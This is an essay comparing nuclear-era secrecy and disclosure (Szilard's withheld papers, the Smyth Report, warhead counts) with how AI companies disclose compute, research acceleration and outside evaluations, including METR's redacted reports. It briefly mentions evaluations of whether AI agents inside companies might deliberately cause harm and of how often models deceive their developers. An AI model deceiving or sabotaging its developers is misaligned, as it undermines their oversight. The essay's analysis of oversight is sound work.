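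People who debate AI secrecy often cite nuclear history because it includes several choices about what to publish. Physicists began withholding papers in 1940, the US government published a book about the bomb days after using it, and later governments released reactor science and eventually the size of the stockpile.

### Szilard asks physicists to keep quiet

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that if each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei in a chain reaction that might power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard tried to keep this knowledge from Germany.

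Only two laboratories were then looking hard for the extra neutrons, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, and the other Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris. Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists keep sending their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed to help. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to hold back the Columbia results.

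Joliot-Curie refused to join the proposed secrecy agreement in April 1939. The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that a journal had already published (*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*). Weart gives several other reasons. Szilard had promised in February to send a cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy, but none came for weeks, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement proposed by two refugees. They also worried about losing credit for their discoveries, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. A news release had wrongly suggested that an American group had discovered the neutrons first.

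On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and both countries began official research. Still, Szilard's plan might not have delayed either country for long. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that after hearing about fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another.

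### Which withheld papers mattered

American physicists became more willing to keep secrets after Germany invaded France. In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee, in which the government took no part, let harmless papers through and circulated the sensitive ones among a few researchers. Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates so that their authors would get credit.

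Two of the most important secrets were about reactors. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium more easily. Fermi found that very pure graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Louis Turner at Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later called plutonium, which could fuel a bomb. Szilard helped persuade both men to withhold their results. The table, drawn from Weart and Ord, compares these results with related findings that scientists published.

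| Finding | Published or withheld | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite works as a moderator (US, spring 1940) | Withheld | German scientists measured graphite wrongly and relied on scarce heavy water instead |
| Graphite works as a moderator (Soviet Union, 1940) | Published in an American journal | Germany and Britain apparently missed it |
| Uranium can turn into neptunium, which decays into plutonium (US, June 1940) | First step published | Soviet scientists recognised its importance about three years later |
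| Plutonium could fuel a bomb (US, May 1940) | Withheld | German scientists had the idea by July 1940; the Soviets learned of it from spies in 1943 |

The graphite result is the best evidence that withholding one detail can hinder a rival. Germany never obtained enough heavy water, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it. Weart thinks publishing the American measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But if German scientists overlooked the Soviet paper, they could have overlooked Fermi's too, although Fermi was much better known.

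Withholding Turner's paper delayed the Germans by two months at most. The neptunium paper was freely available but did little for Soviet scientists until spies told them about plutonium. This is an example of Bostrom's attention hazard, because the spies helped them see why a published result mattered.

### Flyorov notices the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, read recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer published articles on nuclear physics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume research and build a bomb.

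Anyone who followed American physics during the war could have noticed that less research was being published. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. The same item reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship".

Popular accounts may exaggerate what Flyorov's letter achieved, because the Soviet government had other warnings. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* had already urged the military to use atomic energy in February 1941. Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American projects shortly after Germany invaded that June, according to *Bomb Geographies* by Högselius and Klüppelberg. John Cairncross, a spy in London, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb that September. According to an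 archive's summary of a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet project, both scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small weapons programme in late 1942 and early 1943.

Even the date of the inference is uncertain. Ord writes that in 1940, two years before Flyorov's letter, Soviet scientists noticed that prominent names were disappearing from American journals. Several people may have noticed the change at different times.

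The American silence was informative because governments did not know whether a bomb was practical. Ord compares the decision to an auction in which every bidder pays, even the losers. A government could spend a fortune and still run out of money or time before it had a bomb. Evidence that a rival considered the project worthwhile made the risk look more worth taking. In a letter quoted in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, Flyorov complained to Stalin that people dismissed the idea as too good to be true. The silence was some evidence that they were wrong, although it didn't help Soviet engineers build a bomb.

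### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released Henry DeWolf Smyth's history of the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the programme, had commissioned the history from Smyth, a Princeton physicist. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) shows how differently the two men introduced it. Smyth wrote that citizens could make wise decisions about national policy "only if they are informed". Groves warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more information without permission could face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

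Both men wanted to publish, but for different reasons. Groves wanted a clear line between what the thousands of people about to leave the project could and could not discuss. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was reluctant, but he decided that a carefully prepared statement was "the lesser evil" because it would let the government speak before others did, according to a diary entry quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2008). President Truman made the final decision.

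Officials gave Smyth written rules about what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to meet at least one further condition. For example, a fact could qualify if competent scientists already knew it or could work it out once they knew the bomb worked, or if a small team in a good college laboratory could discover it within a year. Smyth recalled in an account published by the IAEA that Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, checked the final draft against these rules paragraph by paragraph.

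This process left basic nuclear physics in the book, but Smyth had to remove the work on implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates, along with the metallurgy and much of the chemistry. The published book has two paragraphs about Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state, although Hanford used a fifth of the project's resources. Chemists and metallurgists wrote angry letters to Smyth for years. The cuts gave the public a misleading account of how the United States had built the bomb, with a lot about physics and little about the factories and materials that had taken most of the money.

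Groves thought foreign scientists could easily learn the general approach from newspapers, so he concentrated on protecting technical details. Critics replied that the general approach was the valuable part because it showed which routes to a bomb had worked. A country that followed one of those routes, they argued, would work out the details itself.

The Soviet Union quickly translated the book, but Ord thinks it added relatively little to what Soviet scientists already had. Soviet spies had supplied about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, including detailed designs, so the book mainly helped confirm the spies' reports, which were sometimes unreliable. Ord thinks it would have been a great help to a country without spies.

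One deletion may have backfired. The first edition mentioned that unexpected "poisoning", the build-up of substances that absorb neutrons, had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from working. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition. In 1948 an American physicist found it in the Russian translation, which was based mainly on the edition without it, so someone had evidently compared the two. Ord concludes that the deletion alerted Soviet scientists to the problem, which is plausible, though the translation doesn't show how much this helped them.

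The Smyth Report left open what else scientists could publish. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to lead a committee on the question. *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's OSTI, explains that the committee sorted the project's research into three groups: topics to release immediately, those whose release would help the country's welfare and long-term security, and those to keep secret. The committee doubted that hiding scientific information could protect the country for long. Reviewers had released only about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many outside scientists considered insignificant.

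Congress chose a stricter approach in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a sweeping legal category called "restricted data". *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how a manuscript by nine young physicists on the futility of scientific secrecy soon became a test of how freely people could discuss nuclear weapons.

### Reactors in 1955 and warheads in 2010

By the mid-1950s the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly and wanted to promote nuclear power abroad. In August 1955 scientists from 73 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments released much of their reactor science, including measurements of how readily uranium and plutonium undergo fission. When American, British, French and Soviet scientists compared these measurements, they found that each country had been keeping much the same figures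 secret from the others.

The conference also spread knowledge with a military use. French and American scientists described ways to separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. India finished a separation plant in 1964 and tested a nuclear explosive ten years later. The published papers would have been of little use without a reactor, which Canada supplied. India also had American heavy water and scientists who had trained abroad, so it's hard to say how much the papers contributed.

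The number of American warheads stayed secret for much longer. In 1994 the Energy Department released yearly totals up to 1961. In May 2010 the Pentagon published the later ones, including a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967 and a then-current stockpile of 5,113. Independent analysts had estimated about 5,100, so a well-informed rival learned almost nothing new from the official figure, and it did not help anyone trying to build a bomb.

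The release did not start a lasting international custom. Britain announced an upper limit for its own stockpile later that month, but Russia and China published no comparable total. The first Trump administration stopped updating the American figure, and the Biden administration resumed publication in 2021.

Like a warhead count, the total compute used to train a model shows the size of an effort but not how to reproduce it. The United States had more reason to hide its warhead count in 1946 than in 2010, because a rival who learned that it had only seven bombs might have acted more boldly. Similarly, an AI company has more reason to hide the size of an unfinished training run than that of a released model.

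### Was knowledge or uranium the obstacle?

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found conflicting views on secrecy. Hatz argues that even the differences between the two technologies, which critics often say are too great for a comparison, can show why a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

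The most important difference between nuclear secrets and AI training details is the role of materials. By Ord's figures, about 80% of the Manhattan Project's money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which mostly produced uranium and plutonium for bombs, while only about 8% went to scientific work. Wellerstein writes in *Restricted Data*, as quoted by Los Alamos National Laboratory, that without raw uranium, "no amount of knowledge could possibly make an atomic bomb". Britain, for example, did not test its own bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union and seven after the United States, even though its scientists had worked on the American one.

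The United States could therefore publish the Smyth Report knowing that its readers would still need enormous factories. The leading AI companies' competitors already have large data centres, and Kaplan's claim that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in AI suggests that a new training method could help them almost immediately. The Smyth Report's limited damage is therefore weak evidence that publishing frontier training methods would be safe.

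Better methods eventually weakened the material barrier to nuclear weapons too. Wartime engineers in America, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on centrifuges for enriching uranium. After the war, small teams got centrifuges to work using existing engineering techniques, and the machines were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. If AI training becomes three times as efficient each year, it will be 50 times as efficient in about three and a half years. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb* also predicts that there will be much more efficient ways to train AI, and that a pause would make it more likely that several companies or countries reach the same capability at about the same time.

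### Companies that sell what they build

Szilard's plan for physicists to withhold papers failed in 1939, which shows that a voluntary agreement can fail when one capable group refuses to join. It doesn't show that AI companies will find it hard to agree to keep secrets, because they have the opposite incentive. Szilard had to ask academics to give up publications their careers depended on, and he even suggested paying young physicists extra for papers they withheld. AI companies can earn money from a secret method, and they already pay the people who know it.

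The fact that a bomb was possible was among the most valuable nuclear secrets, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as the bombing of Hiroshima confirmed it. A company can keep the equivalent secret about an AI model only if it uses the model internally, because selling access would reveal what the model can do. Flyorov's method would also work less well today, because the leading AI companies already publish so little about training. A rival could still learn something if a well-known researcher stopped publishing on a subject.

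Zaidi and Dafoe list secrecy as a difference between AI and early nuclear technology, because AI in 2021 was more public and international. That difference has shrunk as frontier AI companies have become more secretive.

Ord uses the record of Soviet spying to argue that AI developers can't postpone safety research until just before they build a very powerful system. Even with security like that at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Ord expects key ideas to leak within two months to two years, leaving the leading developer almost no time for extra safety work. But a two-year lead would be useful, and so would the six months in Bostrom's example. Ord's range therefore supports starting safety work early more clearly than giving up on secrecy.

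The Soviets also had unusual advantages, including hundreds of communist sympathisers at British universities and a wartime alliance with the countries they spied on. Ord acknowledges this but suspects that spying will remain effective. Historians often estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which applies this history to AI, the Soviet Union would have been able to build a bomb within a few years anyway.

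### What secrecy did to American decisions

Groves's control of information gave him influence far beyond building the bomb. He could win an argument by pointing out that his opponents had not seen the evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he convinced Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Szilard and two senior science officials expected the Soviet Union to catch up much sooner, but secrecy rules stopped them from making their case widely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

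The public was poorly informed too. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, while 90% believed that other countries would soon build one anyway. That autumn Groves shocked the audience at a public hearing by saying that an atomic war would cause "only" 40 million American casualties.

This part of the comparison applies well to AI because it depends on how organisations behave, not on the properties of uranium. An AI executive who has seen confidential test results can dismiss critics much as Groves did. The main difference is that Groves could threaten people with prosecution and had no American competitor. Several companies now build frontier AI, and their researchers can contradict one another in public, although they can't see their rivals' internal evidence.

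The public may need to know even more about AI than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. After Hiroshima, people could see what a nuclear weapon did without understanding how it worked. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory. A voter who wants to judge those risks therefore needs evidence from inside the companies, such as how often a model deceives its developers.

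### Counting uranium and counting chips

In 1946 a group of American officials and scientists proposed the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Oppenheimer, who wrote most of it, believed that international control had to rest on something other than secrecy, so the plan focused on controlling uranium. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. The Soviet Union rejected it, and talks failed by the end of the year.

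Zaidi and Dafoe think several things doomed the Baruch Plan, including conflicting interests around the world and growing mistrust. Secrecy may have added to the mistrust. In February 1946, news of Soviet atomic spies frightened the American public, reduced support for cooperation and strengthened officials who wanted tighter military control. Hatz cites another study, which concluded that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The study warned that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

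The AI Futures Project's Plan A resembles Oppenheimer's approach because it would publish AI research and control chips. It would also let China catch up, to avoid the objection the Soviets raised to the Baruch Plan. But Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that nuclear technology has no equivalent of a finished model whose weights anyone can copy. Inspectors who count chips would also have to keep revising their limits as training methods improved, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes slowly.

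## Whether delayed, approximate or supervised disclosure can serve both aims

Gregory Breit's wartime committee withheld sensitive papers on fission but expected to print them later with their original dates. AI companies could likewise publish each training detail once it is too old to help a rival much. They could also publish a rough figure promptly, or show the exact figure confidentially to an intermediary that reports its conclusions to the public. Companies have tried versions of all three arrangements since 2025, mostly on terms they set themselves.

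### Publishing after a delay

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before publishing them. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing a paper like Google's 2017 one on the Transformer, which OpenAI and others went on to use. According to one employee, the company had also blocked a paper that showed its Gemini model comparing badly with rivals. A large company can evidently tolerate a fixed delay, but Google DeepMind also decided which papers to delay and which never to publish.

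Delay works best when information loses its value to rivals faster than its value to the public. Compute totals fit that description well, because a figure published six months late is nearly as useful for estimating algorithmic progress. Delay suits training methods less well. DeepSeek matched o1 about four months after OpenAI previewed it, so DeepSeek would have gained little if OpenAI had published o1's training procedure after six months. Developers further behind would have gained more, and Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that they may be the ones to worry about.

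A rule that allows a long delay can still inform outsiders sooner than voluntary disclosure. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster around March 2026, but the company didn't publish the loss curve until 22 November. If a rule had required it to publish each model's loss within six months, outsiders would have seen the change by about September.

A six-month delay, however, makes disclosure useless for warning people. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026. Six months later, the public had been using Fable 5, a more capable model, for eleven weeks.

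A delay rule also needs a starting date. If the delay starts when a company releases a model, it never starts for a model that the company uses only internally, the case that worries Kokotajlo most. Starting the delay when training ends would cover those models too. The company must not be able to extend the delay whenever it likes, or Bostrom's objection to promises that a developer can withdraw would apply.

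### Publishing a rough figure

A company could report its compute figures in bands, with edges at 10^25, 3.2 × 10^25, 10^26 and so on. The top of each band would be about 3.2 times the bottom.

Suppose a developer's largest training run grows fivefold a year and it publishes the band six months late. By then, the current figure would be about 2.2 times (√5) the one the band describes. The top of the band is about 3.2 times the bottom, so a reader who took the bottom as the current figure could be too low by a factor of about 7. Multiplying the middle of the band by 2.2 would give an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the truth, if growth continued as expected. By comparison, Epoch AI's "speculative" estimates can be wrong by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

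Publishing bands this wide would have corrected a mistake about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. Vladimir Nesov's two estimates of their training compute, 3 × 10^26 and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, fall in different bands, so Anthropic could have shown which was closer without revealing any model's exact total. The bands also divide at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the European and American legal thresholds, so readers could tell which models each law covers.

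Bands are poor at showing short-term growth. If a company moves up one band in a year, its compute might have barely grown or grown almost tenfold. The problem shrinks over longer periods. A company that moves up four bands in three years has increased its compute between 32-fold and 316-fold, or between 3.2-fold and 6.8-fold a year.

The same blurring protects the company from rivals looking for signs of a more efficient method. A threefold gain in efficiency, roughly what Aschenbrenner expected within a year, is about the width of one band, so a rival often couldn't tell whether the gain was real.

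Companies can also publish shares or ratios, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it reported training compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. In September 2026 Anthropic published measures of how it used its compute, how much of its research was led by AI systems, and how people oversaw those systems. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

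Outsiders could use the 26% figure without knowing anything about Anthropic's methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's data and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. But Anthropic chose what counts as leading a piece of research, and its own models did the rating. Outsiders have no other figures to check the 26% against, so its reliability depends on Anthropic's method, which is a reason to let an outsider look at the records.

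### An outsider inside four companies

METR's largest published exercise of this kind is its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a company might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read those models' written reasoning and see unpublished evidence about how the companies keep control of their agents.

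METR gave each company a private report. Each company could then approve which of its unpublished evidence appeared in the public version, but no company had editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that it had left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the public version noted otherwise.

METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 had gone much the same way. Lucas Sato, who worked on it, listed the redactions on LessWrong: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. None of them affected METR's conclusions.

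These are good results for supervised disclosure, though they don't resolve Cotra's complaint that METR could ask only about dangers it had already thought of. The questions were also about safety, and a company can often answer those without revealing how it trains its models. In its next major assessment, METR asked how fast Anthropic's research was going, and the evidence for that is close to what a competitor would most like to know.

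### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, from 12 August to 29 October, METR staff held around fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

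METR compared Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI capability index.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
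| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, if the pace of progress doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That conclusion is useful to forecasters, and METR could share it without publishing any compute totals.

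But readers can't check it, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Bottlenecks matter because they could stop the acceleration. Mowshowitz summarises METR as finding none that would do so, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding.

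METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It did so prominently, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more harmful, because outside experts are most useful when the evidence is hard to interpret.

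There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it probably didn't just find what it was looking for. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Other facts are less reassuring. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator in that position may choose not to raise some objections.

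Readers can use even a heavily redacted report to hold a company to its own rules. The day after METR published its report, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared the findings with Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted version. She concluded from the public one that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

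Anthropic had said in a securities filing that week that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had done so, citing what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's report may have hastened that statement, but the earlier filing suggests Anthropic would have made it anyway.

### Two versions of one risk report

An intermediary can also compare a company's public statements with what it writes privately. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

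METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

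The public wording was accurate by the central estimate but still misleading. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at about a twofold speed-up, and readers could not tell that the company was so close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

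Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about this difference without METR. Anthropic deserves some credit too, because it had the right to redact the private wording but it let METR publish it. However, when METR reviewed the company's February risk report, it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the unpublished evidence.

### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September 2026 Amodei promised outside reviewers the freedom to publish their main findings unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. The following month Reuters reported that both companies had been asking for considerable control over what reviewers could publish. The Reuters account, summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), came from two people who knew about the talks. Both companies feared that reviewers working in their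 offices would take secrets to rivals. The proposals included having company staff watch the reviewers and forbidding anyone to review two companies at once.

The second proposal would have a disadvantage for the public, because a reviewer who has seen only one company's records can't say whether its practices are unusual. METR's four-company report would have been harder to produce if each company had needed a separate team.

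Both companies disputed parts of the story. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. For new firms, it said, it kept the right to review and approve reports until those firms knew its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cut confidential details, and reviewers were free to tell readers when the cuts were large. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed.

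A week later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would have employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic could still require some redactions. Under similar terms for its November report, METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence readers saw. Anthropic can therefore keep Amodei's promise about main findings even when the public sees very little of the evidence.

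Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of material too commercially sensitive to share publicly. Seven weeks later, it disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had been trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Either it had changed its mind about what was safe to publish, or it had decided that the benefit outweighed the harm. In both cases, a company's first judgment that a detail is too sensitive to publish shouldn't be treated as final.

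The companies have some reason to fear leaks. In a security update, METR (2026) described two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by accident, but they failed. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and it probably has less money for security than any of them.

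### Audited accounts of compute

An auditor could do a narrower job than METR's, much as a financial auditor checks a company's accounts without judging its products. Larsen and Dean proposed in November 2026 that companies log every job that runs on their chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the company would also keep the code and datasets on file. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities.

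The public would see only the percentage of a company's compute that goes to each use, perhaps every two weeks, along with how the figures were calculated and an estimate of the error. In one example, 64% goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to other research and 4% to checks for misuse, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% serves customers whose conversations the company later uses in training. Rivals would learn something about the company's priorities but nothing about its methods.

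The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from those it had counted as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If it had mislabelled a tenth of that compute, the chance that the sample would include at least one mislabelled project is 1 − 0.9^30, or 96%. If it had mislabelled only 2%, the chance would be 45%, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include at least one. Readers would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled, and a company trying to cheat would word the description carefully.

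Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version would work against a company determined to cheat. The company might rent unlogged chips or present capabilities research as safety work. They estimate that with stronger checks, auditors could limit the error to about 6%.

With an error of 6%, auditors could still see a company's broad priorities, but they might confirm the percentages and miss a frontier training run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 6% of that is about $600 million, enough for four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at the chip price assumed earlier.

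Percentages can also hide growth. In one of Larsen and Dean's examples, a company that slows down cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities from 66% to 20%. If its total compute quadrupled over the same period, as Anthropic's spending has each year, its capabilities compute would rise from 66 units out of 100 to 80 out of 400. The public would therefore also need to know the company's total compute, though a range would be enough.

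The proposal relies on companies having something to lose if they lie. Larsen and Dean would start by including the accounts in the safety frameworks that California requires, and later move them into financial disclosures or put them under a law with serious penalties. No company has yet published accounts like these. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have covered some of the same information.

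### Trade secrets in transparency laws

A law can require disclosure and still let companies decide what the public sees. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) examines bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. All four would have required developers to publish safety plans but let them redact whatever they considered necessary to protect trade secrets.

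Almost any commercial information can be a trade secret if the company keeps it confidential and it is valuable because competitors don't have it. Examples include architecture, training data, compute and even knowledge of which experiments failed. A company's test for a dangerous ability could qualify too. If a competitor could copy the test after learning its basic idea, the company might lawfully remove the entire description from its safety plan.

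The bills would have required developers to describe and justify their redactions, but only as far as they could without revealing the secret. Outside California, state officials could ask for the full document, though the bills did not explain what officials could do after reading it. The Illinois and Michigan bills also required a yearly audit. Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer would have the expertise or the interest to argue about trade secrets.

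Hattingh proposed barring companies from using trade secrecy to withhold facts that the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk, though they could still withhold those facts for other reasons, such as national security. Companies would send their redactions to the state's attorney general, who could challenge them. The company would have a hearing and could suggest another way to disclose the information.

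The timing of such a rule matters because American law treats trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not publish pesticide data it had promised to keep secret, but could publish data Monsanto submitted after a new law had ended that promise. In 2002 an appeals court went further. It protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists, even though no official had promised secrecy, because the companies had long been able to keep them secret. Hattingh worries that if early AI laws protect every trade secret, companies will be able to argue that later disclosure laws take their property unfairly.

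That is a good reason to include a public-interest exception early. It is less clear that an attorney general should apply it. Lawyers in a state office may not be able to tell whether an intermediate measure of pretraining progress would help a competitor, and they can't undo a mistaken publication. An independent body with technical staff, which Hattingh mentions as an alternative, would be better able to decide.

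### Who can overrule a redaction

The arrangements differ in who has the last word:

| Arrangement | Who decides what to remove | What readers learn about the removals | Who can overrule the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report | Each company, for its own evidence | Whether they affected METR's conclusions | Nobody |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic | Their general subjects and whether they mattered | Nobody |
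| California's 2025 bill | The developer | A description and a reason, where possible | The bill names nobody |
| New York, Michigan and Illinois bills, 2025 | The developer | A description and a reason, where possible | Unclear, though officials may read the original |
| US rules on hazardous chemicals | The company, at first | Varies | The government, and members of the public can petition for a challenge |

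In November 2026 a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's full report, without the company's redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

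The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz had made a similar suggestion about the US Congress, which could use a subpoena.

A confidential copy would not give the public any more evidence, and the MPs might understand it less well than METR did. But the MPs don't depend on Anthropic for future access, so they would be freer to say that Anthropic had removed too much. Anthropic could reasonably worry that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, but it could reduce that risk by letting a few MPs and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room.

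Redactions could also expire. A company might have to publish the withheld evidence after a year unless it persuaded an independent body that the evidence was still dangerous. Some of it would still be dangerous, especially descriptions of training methods the company still used. But Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by about seven months on average, so Anthropic's 2026 progress estimates would probably not help Chinese developers much by late 2027. Researchers could still use them to check whether METR had been right.
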